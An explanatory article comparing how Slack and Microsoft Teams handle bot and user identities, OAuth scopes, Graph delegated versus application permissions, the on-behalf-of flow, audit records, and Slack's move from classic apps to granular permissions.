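# Identity and permission models for bots in Slack and Microsoft Teams

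## Apps, bots and tokens in team messaging

Organizations use Slack and Microsoft Teams for internal messaging, in named channels and private chats, and for sharing files and holding calls. They also connect outside software, such as calendars that post reminders, code hosts that post notices of changes and, more recently, assistants built on language models. This software is used in the same place as conversations about salaries, customers and unfinished products. Slack and Microsoft each use identities and permissions to limit what it can read and do, and the same concepts explain most of both systems.

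A Slack workspace is one organization's instance of the service, with its users, data and installed apps. Microsoft's equivalent is a tenant, which covers all of Microsoft 365, so Teams shares it with the organization's email, files and calendars.

### Channels, chats and guests

Any member of a Slack workspace can join a public channel, while private channels require an invitation. Direct messages are between two people or between a person and a bot, and group direct messages are private conversations without a name. Slack's *Conversation object* documents the data record that represents these differences to developers as yes-or-no fields. One of the fields, `is_member`, records whether the account making the request belongs to the conversation.

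A public Slack channel is open to everyone in the workspace except guests, who are typically contractors or clients. Slack limits single-channel guests to one channel and multi-channel guests to the channels somebody has added them to. Slack Connect lets up to 250 organizations share one channel. Each organization sets the channel to public or private on its own side, so the same channel can be open to everybody at one company and invitation-only at another. People from the other companies can see a bot in the channel and anything it posts there, so Slack advises developers to have their apps expose less information in shared channels by default.

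Teams adds a layer by grouping people into teams, each with its own channels. The whole team can read standard channels, private channels are for some of its members, and shared channels can include people from outside the team. Slack users may misread the word "shared", since a Teams shared channel may include only people within the company. Outsiders join either as guests, who can take part in standard and private channels but not shared ones, or as external participants, who can take part only in shared ones. Teams also has one-to-one and group chats, which belong to no team.

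Bots in Teams used to work only in standard channels. In December 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that apps would also work in private channels, using the same model as shared channels, and by July 2026 the feature was available worldwide. Even if an app is installed for the whole team, somebody has to add it to each private or shared channel separately.

### Apps and their bot users

In both services, an app is software that a developer registers with the platform and somebody installs in a workspace or tenant. It usually runs on the developer's servers. Chen, Gao and colleagues, in *Experimental Security Analysis of the App Model in Business Collaboration Platforms* (2022), point out that neither Slack nor Microsoft receives the code. The platforms' reviewers can try an app with a test account, but they can't read its code, and the developer can change what it does after the review. The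 effective limit on an app is therefore the access the platform grants it.

An app can add features to the service. For example, when a user types `/gcal` in Slack, Google's app shows that user's schedule. An app can also take part in conversations as a bot, or act on a user's behalf. Dropbox's app, for instance, can post a file to a Slack channel so that it appears to come from the user who clicked a button on Dropbox's website.

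The bot user is the account under which an app appears as itself. People can send it direct messages, mention it by name and invite it to channels, as they would a colleague. Slack treats the app and its bot user as separate, though they are easy to confuse because they usually share a name and an icon. In Slack's sample of the reply it sends after an installation, the two have different IDs, and the bot user's ID starts with the same letter as a human's.

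When an app acts for a person, it doesn't use its bot user. *Bot and user tokens explained* (Ussery, 2026), a post by a Slack engineer, lists reading conversations "the bot hasn't been invited to" as one reason to work through a person's account. An employee who sees no bot in a channel's member list therefore can't conclude that no app is reading the channel.

A Slack app sends a token, which is a secret string, with each request. Slack's servers use the token to determine which identity is acting and which permissions it has. A bot token represents the app's own bot user, while a user token represents a particular person. Apps get both types through the same procedure.

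### Installing an app

That procedure follows OAuth 2.0, a standard for granting software limited access to an account without giving it the account's password. Microsoft distinguishes authentication, which is proving that you are who you claim to be, from authorization, which is granting an authenticated party permission to do something. It uses the OpenID Connect protocol for authentication and OAuth 2.0 for authorization.

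OAuth and OpenID Connect are easy to confuse, partly because OpenID Connect is built on OAuth and the screens look alike. Slack has a "Sign in with Slack" button that other websites can use. The sample reply for it in Slack's *oauth.v2.access method* contains a token, but its permissions cover only the person's basic identity, email address, avatar and workspace. A website can use that token to identify the person but not to read any messages. Slack doesn't let developers request these identity permissions together with ordinary ones, so they must go through the authorization procedure separately for each set.

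Now suppose a developer has built an app that posts a weekly digest of a project's private channel. The developer registers it with Slack and receives a client ID, which anyone may see, and a client secret, which stays on the developer's server. The installation then goes as Slack's *Installing via OAuth authorization code flow* lays it out:

1. The app names its scopes. A scope is a named permission for one kind of operation on one kind of data. The developer's website has a link to Slack's authorization page, and the link carries the client ID, the scopes (here `groups:history`, to read messages in private channels, and `chat:write`, to post) and the address to which Slack should send the person afterwards.
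2. A person consents. Slack shows what the app is requesting, and the person approves or walks away. When Chen and colleagues examined the two services in 2021 the choice was all or nothing. Slack has since let developers mark some scopes as optional, and the person installing the app can decline those.
3. Slack sends the person's browser back to the developer's website with a temporary code attached. The code expires after ten minutes.
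4. The developer's server sends the code to Slack, together with the client ID and the client secret, and Slack replies with a token.
5. From then on the server puts the token in the Authorization header, a standard field of a web request, each time it calls Slack.

Slack's guide explains why the app first receives a code instead of a token. The code passes through the person's browser, where it might leak, but it's useless on its own because Slack issues the token only to a caller that also has the client secret, which never goes through the browser. The developer can also send a value named `state` in the first step and check that the same value comes back. If it doesn't, Slack advises treating the authorization as a forgery.

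Slack calls the result a bearer token, which means that anyone who presents the string gets the access. By default the token doesn't expire, so a single consent can stay in force for years. The developer, but not the customer, can opt for tokens that expire after 12 hours and need renewing. If the app later goes through the procedure again and requests more scopes, Slack adds them to the old ones, and the only way to remove a scope is to revoke the whole token.

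Once an app is added to a team in Microsoft Teams, its bot needs no separate consent to receive messages that mention it, reply to them, list the team's channels, or look up members' names and email addresses. The developer must request permissions for anything more. Microsoft's *Understand the permissions of and the information accessed by Teams apps* distinguishes delegated permissions, under which an app acts for a signed-in user and can access only what that user can, from application permissions, under which it acts without a signed-in user. Depending on the tenant's settings, users may be able to consent to delegated permissions, but only an administrator can consent to organization-wide application permissions. Under resource-specific consent, the owner of a team or chat can approve permissions that apply only to that team or chat.

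### Two checks on every request

The `groups:history` scope isn't tied to a particular channel. Slack defines the same list of scopes in advance for every customer, so it can't include one for a single company's project channel. If access depended only on the scope, the digest app could read every private channel in the workspace.

Chen and colleagues describe how both platforms deal with this. On each request the platform's servers first check whether the token has a scope for this kind of data. Then they check whether the acting identity may see this particular conversation. Chen and colleagues call the latter a runtime policy, because people can change its outcome at any time without reinstalling anything. In Slack it mostly comes down to whether the account is on the channel's member list, so "membership check" is a fair name for it. Slack has a separate reading scope for each type of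 conversation:

| Conversation in Slack | Who can get in | Scope for reading its messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public channel | Any member; guests if someone adds them | `channels:history` |
| Private channel | Whoever has an invitation | `groups:history` |
| Direct message | The two parties | `im:history` |
| Group direct message | Its participants | `mpim:history` |

(The odd name `groups:history` is a leftover. Private channels used to be "groups" in Slack's programming interface.)

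Back to the digest app. Its server wants the recent messages in the project channel, and it sends something like this, with the real token in place of the dots:

```
GET /api/conversations.history?channel=C123ABC456
Authorization: Bearer xoxb-...
```

The prefix `xoxb-` marks a bot token, so the app acts as its own bot user. If the developer mistakenly requested `channels:history`, which covers only public channels, a request to read a private channel's messages fails the scope check and Slack returns `missing_scope`. Inviting the bot to the channel won't fix this. Someone has to reinstall the app and approve the missing scope.

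A request with the right scope can still fail if nobody has added the bot to the channel. Slack's *groups:history scope* covers private channels "that your Slack app has been added to". Slack's *conversations.history method* lists two relevant errors, `not_in_channel` for a token without access to the channel and `channel_not_found` for an invalid channel ID. With private conversations, however, developers have received `channel_not_found` even when the ID was correct. Okta's *Get Users in Channel Card Returns "channel_not_found" Even Though the Channel Exists* reports the error when listing a private channel's members, and a developer in the GitHub thread *Not able to add bots to DMs/MPDMs* got it when requesting the details of a group direct message that the app wasn't in. These operations are similar to reading the history, which probably behaves the same way. The error is confusing to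 debug, but it doesn't reveal to software outside a private channel whether the channel exists.

Once a member adds the bot, the same request with the same token succeeds. Slack returns 100 messages by default, and the app can page back through the channel's entire history, including messages from before the bot joined.

In Teams the two levels are harder to see. Chen and colleagues found that users there controlled what a bot could read by mentioning it in the messages meant for it, and Microsoft still says bots receive messages this way by default. But an application permission can remove the conversation-level check. According to Microsoft, an app with such a permission can access any information the permission covers, across the organization. Conversation membership does not limit this access, so the only check is the administrator's consent.

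### Least privilege

Security engineers judge arrangements like these by the principle of least privilege, which holds that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. Slack's *Less Is More* tells developers to follow this principle by requesting the minimum set of scopes, and warns that they'll have to justify each one when they submit an app for review.

Choosing scopes carefully is good advice, but scopes can only partly limit what an app reads. The digest app needs one private channel, and the smallest available scope covers private channels as a class. Channel membership has to limit the app to the one it needs. Even with carefully chosen scopes, a bot can read far too much if people keep inviting it to channels where it has no work to do.

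Chen and colleagues also found gaps in the conversation-level check. Slack, for example, checked whether someone had invited a bot to a channel but gave users no way to limit whom an app could send direct messages to. They count this as a failure of least privilege. They also found failures of complete mediation, the principle that a system should check every access, which they attribute to poor tracking of who created what. Teams, for instance, didn't distinguish a message a person had typed from one an app had sent in that person's name. Their tests date from 2021 and some details have changed since, but they were able to use weaknesses like these to build working attacks on both platforms.

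An app's reach depends on who acts, with which scopes, with whose approval, and in which conversations. The digest app acts as its own bot user, with the scopes `groups:history` and `chat:write`, in one project channel, and was approved by whoever clicked through the consent page. Unlike the other three, approval happens once, and later requests are checked without revisiting it. In 2021, both services by default let any user install any app from any source. Slack's *Security recommendations for approving apps* urges workspace owners to turn on a setting that lets them control what people install. The identity an app acts under can matter even more than its approval. If the developer requests `groups:history` for a user token instead of a bot token, the app can read every private channel that the person who approved it belongs to, even though the scope has the same name.

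## Acting as a bot or as a person

If a project manager named Priya installs the digest app in Slack, the type of token the developer requests determines whose access the app has and whether its weekly summary appears under its own name or Priya's. Developers of Teams apps face a similar choice, but they can also request application permissions, which Slack's bot and user tokens don't offer.

### Two tokens from one installation

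The link that takes Priya to Slack's authorization page can carry two lists of scopes. The `scope` list is for the app's bot user, and the `user_scope` list is for the person approving the app. If the developer fills in both, Priya approves once and the app receives two tokens. With a few fields left out, the sample reply that Slack gives developers looks like this:

```
{
  "ok": true,
  "access_token": "xoxb-17653672481-...",
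  "token_type": "bot",
  "scope": "commands,incoming-webhook",
  "bot_user_id": "U0KRQLJ9H",
  "authed_user": {
    "id": "U1234",
    "scope": "chat:write",
    "access_token": "xoxp-1234",
    "token_type": "user"
  }
}
```

The bot token is at the top level and has two scopes. One lets the app offer slash commands, and the other lets it post through a web address that Slack assigns. The user token is under `authed_user`, next to the ID of the person it represents, and its only scope is `chat:write`. Developers have to keep track of which scope belongs to which token. If the app calls Slack's ordinary posting method with the bot token, the call should fail with `missing_scope`, because in this sample only the user token has `chat:write`.

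A developer can also request `chat:write` for both. The app can then send the same message in either of two ways, and only the token differs:

```
POST /api/chat.postMessage
Authorization: Bearer xoxb-...     (appears under the app's name)

POST /api/chat.postMessage
Authorization: Bearer xoxp-...     (appears under Priya's name)
```

Older Slack apps could set the author with a separate parameter, but for current apps Slack has dropped it and the token alone decides.

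The number of tokens differs too. Slack issues one bot token per app per workspace, according to the software company DevRev. It issues a user token for the person who installs the app and for each person who authenticates with it later, according to Slack's *Tokens*. An app that 300 employees have connected therefore has one bot token and 300 user tokens. Anyone who steals the user tokens from the developer's server can read whatever any of those employees can read, within the scopes each employee approved.

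### What the app can see and do

With `channels:history`, an app that uses a person's token can read any public channel, but one that uses a bot token can read only the public channels its bot is in. The `channels:join` scope lets an app add its bot to public channels without an invitation, but not to private ones. The bot can't read a private channel it isn't in, even if the person who installed the app is a member. For example, if Priya posts a link in a private channel that the app isn't in, Slack won't show the app's preview of the link, because the app's token has no access to the message.

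A bot also cannot take part in direct messages between two people. Slack's reasoning is that a third participant would make the conversation a group direct message. Slack's *chat.postMessage method* allows the app to post there only after one of the two people uses its slash command or shortcut in the conversation. An app with a user token doesn't need this exception because it acts as one of the two people.

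User tokens also allow actions that make sense only for a person, such as changing Priya's status or profile, or reaching channels open only to administrators. However, a bot with the extra scope `chat:write.public` can post in public channels it hasn't joined, while Slack rejects a message sent as a user to a channel the user isn't in.

Slack workflows fall between acting as a bot and acting as a person. A workflow is a sequence of automated steps that somebody starts, for instance by filling in a form. Its steps use a kind of bot token with the prefix `xwfp-`, which expires after 15 minutes or when the step finishes, whichever comes first. Under what Slack calls "borrowed visibility", the workflow can see a private channel that its bot user hasn't joined, but only if the person who started the workflow is in that channel, and the channel is either where the workflow started or one that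 somebody selected in its form. The workflow still can't act as the person. It also gets much less access than a user token would give. If Priya belongs to forty private channels, a user token with `groups:history` gives access to all forty for as long as the token lasts, while a workflow run gives access to one or two for a few minutes.

### Names that don't match the token

The name above a message usually shows which token the app used. But an app with the scope `chat:write.customize` can attach any name and picture to a message it sends as a bot, including a real colleague's name and profile photo. Slack calls this "a powerful ability" and tells developers, as a rule of conduct, to use it only with the person's permission, in response to something the person has just done, and with clear notice beforehand.

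The change is cosmetic. When a developer complained on GitHub that a bot's messages still didn't count as coming from the chosen person, a maintainer of Slack's developer tools replied that the scope changes the name and icon "while the message is still by a bot user". Slack's documentation shows a message record with a field for the displayed name, plus a separate `bot_id` and the subtype `bot_message`. Software that reads the record can therefore tell that a bot posted the message, but a colleague skimming the channel on a phone may well not notice. Apps also can't use Slack's deletion method on messages they have sent in somebody else's name, which makes mistakes in those messages harder to clean up.

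### When the installer leaves

If Priya leaves the company and an administrator deactivates the account, a digest app that runs on Priya's user token stops working. Ussery warns developers about this, and it's one of the main reasons to prefer a bot token. A bot token represents the app, so it should keep working.

Slack's documentation is inconsistent about what happens to an app when the person who installed it is deactivated. Slack tells developers moving from older apps that the deactivation "no longer has an effect on the app", but its installation guide lists the deactivation of whoever first authenticated the app among the events that revoke its tokens. Slack tells customers that bot users, slash commands and incoming webhooks remain active, but that some apps deactivate automatically and apps that need a particular member's permissions "may be fully deactivated".

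The most plausible way to reconcile these is that apps with only a bot token keep working, while apps that also depend on the installer's user token may stop entirely. According to the University of Michigan's *Slack* support page, when a workspace administrator leaves, the apps that administrator installed stop too, and Slack doesn't warn the remaining members. Demoting the administrator to an ordinary member doesn't have this effect. Michigan's cases may involve older apps or apps that used both tokens. Either way, its advice to put one administrator in charge of installing apps, or to keep a record of who installed what, is easy to follow.

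A bot token can also stop working if everyone who maintains the app loses their account. For an app that a company has built for itself, Slack lists these people as collaborators and deactivates the app when none of them has an account left. An owner can reactivate it after adding new collaborators, but Slack then generates a new bot token, and somebody has to update the code that used the old one.

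However, there is a security argument for user tokens. A user token stops working when the person leaves, which is what most companies want for access that belonged to that person. A bot token keeps working, so if Priya leaves and was the only one who cared about the digest, the bot may go on reading the project channel for years after everybody has forgotten why it's there.

Removing an app's bot may not remove all of the app's access. When somebody revokes an app's bot token, Slack removes the bot user from the workspace. According to Slack, the app then appears uninstalled only "if no user tokens for the same app exist". To cut off an app completely, an administrator should uninstall it, which also revokes its tokens for individual users.

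### Bots and service principals in Microsoft's system

In Teams, the account that posts messages in a conversation and the account that has permissions are easier to tell apart, because Microsoft manages them in different places.

A developer first registers the bot with Azure Bot Service, which connects bots to Teams and other messaging services. According to Microsoft, each bot gets an ID that nobody can change or reuse for another bot. The ID belongs to either an app registration or a managed identity in Microsoft Entra, the directory in which a tenant keeps its accounts. A managed identity is an account for software that spares the developer from handling passwords or certificates. Whenever Teams and the bot exchange messages, each sends the other a token from Entra and checks the one it receives. These tokens identify the bot but don't give it access to anyone's mail or files. A user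 can grant that access by signing in during the chat, which is optional and separate from the bot's own sign-in.

(Since July 31, 2025, when Microsoft deprecated the creation of multi-tenant bots, new ones have been single-tenant by default. Such a bot has to get its tokens from the tenant where the developer registered it. Code written with an older Microsoft library requests them from a shared Bot Framework tenant instead, and gets an error saying that the application doesn't exist there.)

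An app registration produces two kinds of record in Entra. The application object is the single master record, stored in the developer's tenant. A service principal represents the app in a particular tenant and receives the app's permissions there. In Microsoft's example, the fictional company Adatum develops a human-resources app, so its tenant contains the application object and a service principal. When administrators at two other fictional companies, Contoso and Fabrikam, consent to the app, Entra creates a service principal in each of their tenants. Each service principal has the permissions that company's administrator granted, so the app's permissions may differ between companies.

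Like a Slack bot user, a service principal represents an app within one organization, regardless of who installed it. But it's a directory entry and doesn't appear in chats, where users see the bot instead. Administrators can find it under Enterprise applications in the Entra admin center, where they can look up the app's permissions, which users consented to which of them, and when the app signed in. Someone investigating what a Teams bot can access should start there, because the bot's behavior in a chat reveals very little about its access.

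### Delegated and application permissions

Most permissions on a service principal are for Microsoft Graph, the programming interface apps use to reach Microsoft 365 data, including Teams messages, email, files and calendars. Microsoft explains the difference between delegated and application permissions using `Files.Read.All`, which exists in both forms. If a user named Tom signs in to an app that has the delegated form, the app can read only files Tom can already open, despite the word "All". These are files he created, files shared with him or a group he belongs to, and files he can open through an administrative role. An app that has the application form can read any file in the organization.

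A delegated request requires authorization for both the app and the user, while an application request requires it only for the app. Microsoft intends application requests for background jobs such as backup, where no user is present or the job needs data from many people.

A delegated permission and an application permission can have the same name, so an administrator reviewing an app has to check the type as well. Entra records consent to delegated permissions in an `OAuth2PermissionGrant` and consent to application permissions in an `appRoleAssignment`. Only a Global Administrator or Privileged Role Administrator can consent to application permissions in Graph.

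Microsoft's *List channel messages* shows that an app can read messages in Teams channels with either delegated or application permissions. The delegated form of `ChannelMessage.Read.All` is limited to what the user can open, while the application form covers the tenant. There is also a form limited to one team. Posting through Graph requires the delegated permission `ChannelMessage.Send`, so a user has to be signed in. Microsoft supports application permissions for posting only during a migration from another system. To post under its own name, an app uses its bot.

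Teams makes an exception for migration. Once an administrator's tools have put a channel or chat into migration mode, an app with the right permission can import old messages under their original authors' names. According to Microsoft, it can also set a historical date on each message. Companies need this to move their archives into Teams, but the name and date on an imported message are only as reliable as the software that imported it.

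### Where the comparison with Slack breaks down

A delegated permission corresponds closely to a scope on a Slack user token, and a Teams bot talks under its own name just as a Slack bot does. The comparison fails for application permissions:

| Access | Private conversations it can read | Name on what it posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slack bot token | Those the bot belongs to | The app's |
| Slack user token | Those the person belongs to | The person's |
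| Teams bot, without extra permissions | By default, only messages that mention it in channels and group chats, plus its own one-to-one chats | The app's |
| Graph, delegated permission | Those the signed-in user can open | The user's |
| Graph, application permission | All that the permission covers, across the tenant | None, except when importing messages |

In Slack, having the app act as itself is usually the cautious choice, because the membership check still limits the bot. In Graph, an app with a tenant-wide application permission has the most power when it acts as itself, so the cautious choice is to act for a user. A developer who knows Slack might reasonably, but mistakenly, assume that acting as the app is the cautious choice on both platforms.

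The number of apps with such access is hard to establish. Longo, Verna and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Permissions*, collected records of more than 8,000 Microsoft 365 apps but could find both a description and a list of permissions for only 1,069. They sorted these into 24 topics by their descriptions and looked for apps whose permissions were unusual for their topic. They report that many apps requested overly broad tenant-wide access. Some could read and change directories, calendars, chats or files across an organization, though this access had no clear connection to their stated purpose.

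The 1,069 apps aren't a random sample. They include apps from the team's own university and others that their automated tool installed in a test tenant, where most installation attempts failed. The method also compares each app with its neighbors, so if nearly every scheduling app requested too much, it wouldn't flag any of them. That would make it more likely to miss excessive permissions than to report them falsely. The finding that most apps don't publish their permissions may matter more to administrators, who often can't see what an app will request until they have to approve it.

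### The on-behalf-of flow

Suppose Priya asks a Teams bot, "When am I free on Thursday?" The bot's service runs on the developer's server, and the answer is in Priya's calendar, which the service has to request from Graph. It could use an application permission to read calendars, but then it could read everyone's. Microsoft's alternative is the on-behalf-of flow, in which the service exchanges a token it received from the user for a token that works at the next service along. Microsoft sets out the steps, which in this case would be:

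1. Priya signs in, and the app in Teams obtains a first token. A field in this token names the bot's service as its intended recipient.
2. The app sends Priya's request to the bot's service along with the first token.
3. The service sends that token to Entra. It adds its own ID and a secret or certificate to prove which service it is, the scopes it wants (here, reading a calendar), and a parameter saying that the request is on behalf of a user.
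4. Entra checks the service's credentials and the first token. If both are valid, it issues a second token, which represents Priya and works only with Graph.
5. The service calls Graph with the second token and receives Priya's calendar, but nobody's that Priya couldn't open.

The service can't forward the first token to Graph, because that token names a different recipient. If services accepted each other's tokens, any service that Priya signed in to could reuse her token elsewhere. For similar reasons, Microsoft warns developers never to pass the second token back to the app on Priya's device.

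The flow works only for users and carries only delegated permissions. This rule is meant to stop people from using a service to gain access they don't have themselves. If Priya can't open the finance director's calendar, a bot acting for her through this flow can't open it either. A background job has no user's token to exchange, so it must use application permissions.

The service has no way to show Priya a consent page when it contacts Entra in the third step, so it needs consent beforehand. The developer can have Priya approve the calendar permission at sign-in, on a combined page that covers both the app and the service behind it, or an administrator can consent for the whole tenant. A tenant may also require extra checks, such as a second sign-in factor, before anyone reaches a particular service. In that case Entra returns the error `interaction_required`, the service passes it back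 to the app, and the app prompts Priya to complete the check.

Microsoft's *Teams Conversation Bot SSO quick-start*, a sample bot, demonstrates this process. It asks for the user's consent, exchanges the token, calls Graph and posts the result, and it keeps the user signed in until they type "logout". Group chats were harder to support because one member's sign-in shouldn't involve the others. Since November 2025, bots in group chats have been able to request a token for one member. If that member hasn't yet consented, Teams sends a prompt that only they can see.

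Slack's user tokens achieve much the same result more simply, since the app stores Priya's token and sends it when needed. The main practical difference is how long a stolen token works. In Microsoft's example, the second token is valid for 3,269 seconds, a little under an hour, while a Slack user token lasts indefinitely unless the developer has turned on expiry. However, Microsoft's services can also request a refresh token, and a thief who steals it along with the service's own credentials can get new tokens after the first one expires.

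### Choosing an identity

Ussery recommends bot tokens for most features, with good reason. The app doesn't depend on one employee's account. Colleagues can see that software posted the message, and they can see the bot in the channel and remove it. A bot token is also easier to start with because the developer can add user scopes later, whereas switching from user tokens means asking every user to authorize the app again.

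The case for acting as a person is strongest when the app answers questions from many people with different access. If a bot belongs to both the legal team's private channel and the sales team's, its token lets it read both, whoever is asking. The developer then has to write code to keep the bot from revealing legal's messages to sales. If the app uses each person's own token, the platform applies that person's access to every request, so the developer doesn't have to copy the company's membership lists and keep them up to date.

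The drawback of acting as a user is that mistakes have a larger effect and appear under that user's name. An app with Priya's user token and the `chat:write` scope can send her manager a message that appears to come from her. It therefore makes sense to separate reading from writing. An app can search with the user's token and post the answer with its bot token, so the answer appears under the app's name.

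### What the audit record shows

An investigator looking into an action usually wants to know which software carried it out and who asked for it. The identities described so far tend to record only one of these.

Suppose somebody asks the digest app to summarize the project channel and post the result in a channel with 2,000 members. If the app uses its bot token, the message appears under the app's name. DevRev counts this as an advantage of having one bot identity per workspace, since every action can be traced to one connection. But the trace leads only to the app, and 500 people may be able to give it instructions. Auth0, a company that provides sign-in services, notes that when any app authenticates as itself, the service handling the request receives only the app's identity, even if a user started the request. The developer's server may have a log of who asked, but the customer has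 to request it from the developer and trust that it's complete.

With Priya's user token, the problem is reversed. The message appears under Priya's name, and colleagues can't tell from the name whether she typed it or the app sent it. Chen and colleagues found that in 2021 Teams didn't distinguish these two cases either.

A token can record both the user and the services acting for them. Auth0 supports RFC 8693, a token exchange standard that serves the same purpose as Microsoft's on-behalf-of flow. The new token keeps the user's identity, and Auth0 adds a level to its `act` ("actor") field to record each service the request has passed through. A calendar service that received such a token could log that the digest service read Priya's calendar at her request. This helps only if the calendar service writes the field to its log. The field also can't show whether Priya wanted the action, only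 that the digest service had a valid token from her when it made the request.

### An app that uses both

CodeRabbit, which makes code review software, offers a Slack agent that can act as a bot or as a person. CodeRabbit divides its permissions into three groups. The first consists of the scopes that the workspace grants when somebody installs the app, and the agent uses these baseline scopes for its ordinary work as a bot. The second consists of user scopes, which the agent gets only if a person connects their own Slack account through a separate authorization. CodeRabbit calls this the "act as you" path and describes it as an explicit escalation. The third group is for signing in to CodeRabbit's website and only identifies the person.

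Installing the agent therefore doesn't give it access to anyone's private channels, including the installer's. Employees can use it as a bot without connecting an account, and connecting one affects only that employee's access. This default is sensible and follows Slack's advice to reserve user scopes for cases that need them.

After Priya connects an account, though, the agent has two tokens it could use for Priya's requests, and CodeRabbit's software chooses between them. Slack checks whichever token it receives. It can confirm that Priya authorized the app to read private channels, but not whether the bot's own access would have been enough for the request.

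## OAuth scopes and the move to granular permissions

CodeRabbit's agent has two tokens, and Slack's servers check the scopes of whichever one it sends. Scope names are short and follow a pattern, so an administrator can learn to read them quickly, but similar names can grant different access. An app with `channels:read` can list a workspace's public channels but needs `channels:history` to read the messages in them.

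### Reading a Slack scope

A Slack scope names a resource and an action, separated by a colon. Slack's *Legacy OAuth scopes* describes three kinds of action: `read` covers information about a resource, `write` covers creating or changing it, and `history` covers the message archive. `read` is easy to confuse with `history`, but it can be used without access to messages. For example, according to Stack Internal's *Slack Granular Bot Permissions, Scopes, and Optional Functionality*, its app uses `channels:read` to let people choose a notification channel from the public channels its bot already belongs to.

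Some scopes have a suffix after a dot, which adds an ability to the basic scope:

| Scope | What it permits | What still limits it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `channels:history` | Reading messages in public channels | A bot must be in the channel |
| `groups:history` | Reading messages in private channels | The bot or person must be in the channel |
| `chat:write` | Posting messages | The bot or person must be in the conversation |
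| `chat:write.public` | Posting in public channels the bot hasn't joined | Private channels still require an invitation |
| `chat:write.customize` | Choosing the name and picture on a bot's message | The message record still identifies a bot |

A scope doesn't specify a channel, date range, time of day, or purpose. An app that counts mentions of outages and an app that copies every message into a database both need `channels:history`, and the consent page describes the scope in the same way for both. Developers do have to state a purpose in the justifications they submit to Slack's Marketplace, its public catalog of apps. Slack rejects "Allows the app to read channel information" because it only restates the scope's definition, and requires developers to name the feature that needs the scope. This explanation goes to a reviewer, and Slack's servers don't check it when the app later requests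 messages.

Conversely, one feature can require several scopes. Informatica's *Scopes in Slack* lists all four history scopes as requirements for its data connector's single operation for reading conversation history. A company that only wants to analyze public channels should check whether it can leave out the three for private conversations, especially if the connector uses a person's token.

Developers can check for leftover permissions by comparing two headers in Slack's API responses. The `x-oauth-scopes` header lists the scopes the token has, and `x-accepted-oauth-scopes` lists the scopes the operation checks for. In Slack's example, the operation checks only for `files:read`, but the app's token would also let it post in any public channel. Slack advises developers to name the feature that uses each scope before they release an app, and to remove any scope they can't match to a feature.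 It warns in particular about scopes that developers add while building the app and then forget.

### Microsoft's resource, operation and constraint

Microsoft Graph permissions follow the pattern `resource.operation.constraint`. The delegated permission `User.Read` lets an app read the signed-in user's profile. `User.Read.All` lets it read the full profiles of everyone in the organization, including job titles and managers. Users can normally approve `User.Read` for themselves, but `User.Read.All` requires an administrator's approval.

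"Constraint" is a slightly misleading name for the third part, since adding `All` widens the permission. Other constraints narrow it, such as `.Group` in `ChannelMessage.Read.Group`, which marks a resource-specific permission for one team's channels.

A permission with no constraint in its name can also grant broad access. As an application permission, for example, `Mail.Read` covers every mailbox in the organization unless an administrator has set a separate restriction.

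The first part of a Slack scope's name identifies the type of conversation it covers, with `channels` for public channels and `groups` for private ones. Slack has no equivalent of the `.Group` ending in Teams permissions, so a Slack scope can't be limited to one team's conversations.

### One scope for every bot

Slack introduced OAuth scopes in November 2015, along with what it now calls classic apps. The earliest scopes were broad. One, `read`, covered many types of data, and another, `client`, let an app receive all of a workspace's events in real time. Slack later discouraged both in favor of separate scopes for files, searches, reactions and so on.

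Those separate scopes applied to user tokens. A classic app that needed a bot user requested a single scope called `bot`, which came with a fixed set of abilities. Developers had to choose between narrow permissions on a token that depended on one employee's account and an independent bot with more access than it needed. Some features weren't available to bots at all, so an app that needed them had to request user scopes as well.

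Scope names in the classic system could also have a third part, which Slack called the perspective. An app requested `chat:write:user` to post as a person and `chat:write:bot` to post as itself. Current apps use `chat:write` for both.

On October 22, 2019, *Introducing a dramatically upgraded Slack app toolkit* (Elliott, 2019) announced an open beta of the replacement, granular permissions, which let developers choose individual scopes for a bot. Elliott, who ran Slack's developer platform, conceded that the old "blanket set of scopes" might allow more than customers wanted or developers needed. Companies also had a commercial reason to want the change, since administrators approve apps more readily when they can see what the apps will do.

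The new apps also attached slash commands and incoming webhooks to the bot user instead of the person who installed the app. Slack's *Migrating classic apps* describes this as a fix for features that used to disappear unexpectedly when that person left.

### A daily summary under both systems

Slack's example of a modest app is a bot that posts a daily summary to a channel. Suppose the bot gets its figures from the company's support system and posts the number of open tickets each morning. If it already has the channel's ID and somebody has invited it to the channel, it needs only the `chat:write` scope.

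The same bot as a classic app would have requested the umbrella scope. The abilities below come from Slack's migration guides and Slack's *Legacy bot users*:

| Ability | Umbrella `bot` scope | Only `chat:write` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Post in the channel it belongs to | Yes | Yes |
| Post in public channels it hasn't joined | Yes | No, needs `chat:write.public` |
| Change the name and icon on its messages | Yes | No, needs `chat:write.customize` |
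| Receive what people write in its channels | Yes | No, needs a history scope |
| Register calls and add remote files | Yes | No, needs separate scopes |

The bot uses only the first row. The other rows matter if someone steals its token. With the classic token, a thief could follow the conversation in the bot's channel and post in any public channel under a colleague's name and photo. The granular token would limit the thief to posting false ticket counts in one channel under the bot's own name.

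A bot that summarizes a channel's messages instead of support tickets needs `channels:history` or `groups:history`, so anyone with its stolen token could read the channel's archive. Granular scopes help most when an app's job is narrow. A bot that has to read conversations will need powerful scopes under any system.

Granular scopes make the consent page longer. Workato's *Moving to granular permission scopes* tells customers of Workbot, its automation bot, to select 11 bot scopes in place of the umbrella scope. An administrator who remembers the old page may think the app is requesting more access, even though it has no more than before. Slack anticipates this complaint and calls the longer list "a better, more honest representation" of what an app can do.

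Migrating a classic Slack app to granular permissions doesn't by itself reduce the app's access. Slack's tool for updating classic apps preselects every scope that the old umbrella scope contained, and the developer has to uncheck the unnecessary ones. Slack says most apps don't need the full set, but if the developer leaves every box checked, the updated app keeps its old access.

### Why classic apps still work

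Slack has spent longer trying to retire classic apps than it spent promoting them. Slack's *Discontinuing support for legacy custom bots and classic apps* gives most of the dates:

| Date | Change |
| --- | --- |
| November 2015 | Slack launches classic apps |
| October 2019 | Slack launches apps with granular permissions |
| December 2020 | The Marketplace stops accepting new classic apps |
| May 27, 2022 | The Marketplace requires granular permissions |
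| June 4, 2024 | Developers can no longer create classic apps |
| March 31, 2025 | Legacy custom bots stop working |
| December 8, 2025 | Slack pauses the retirement of classic apps |

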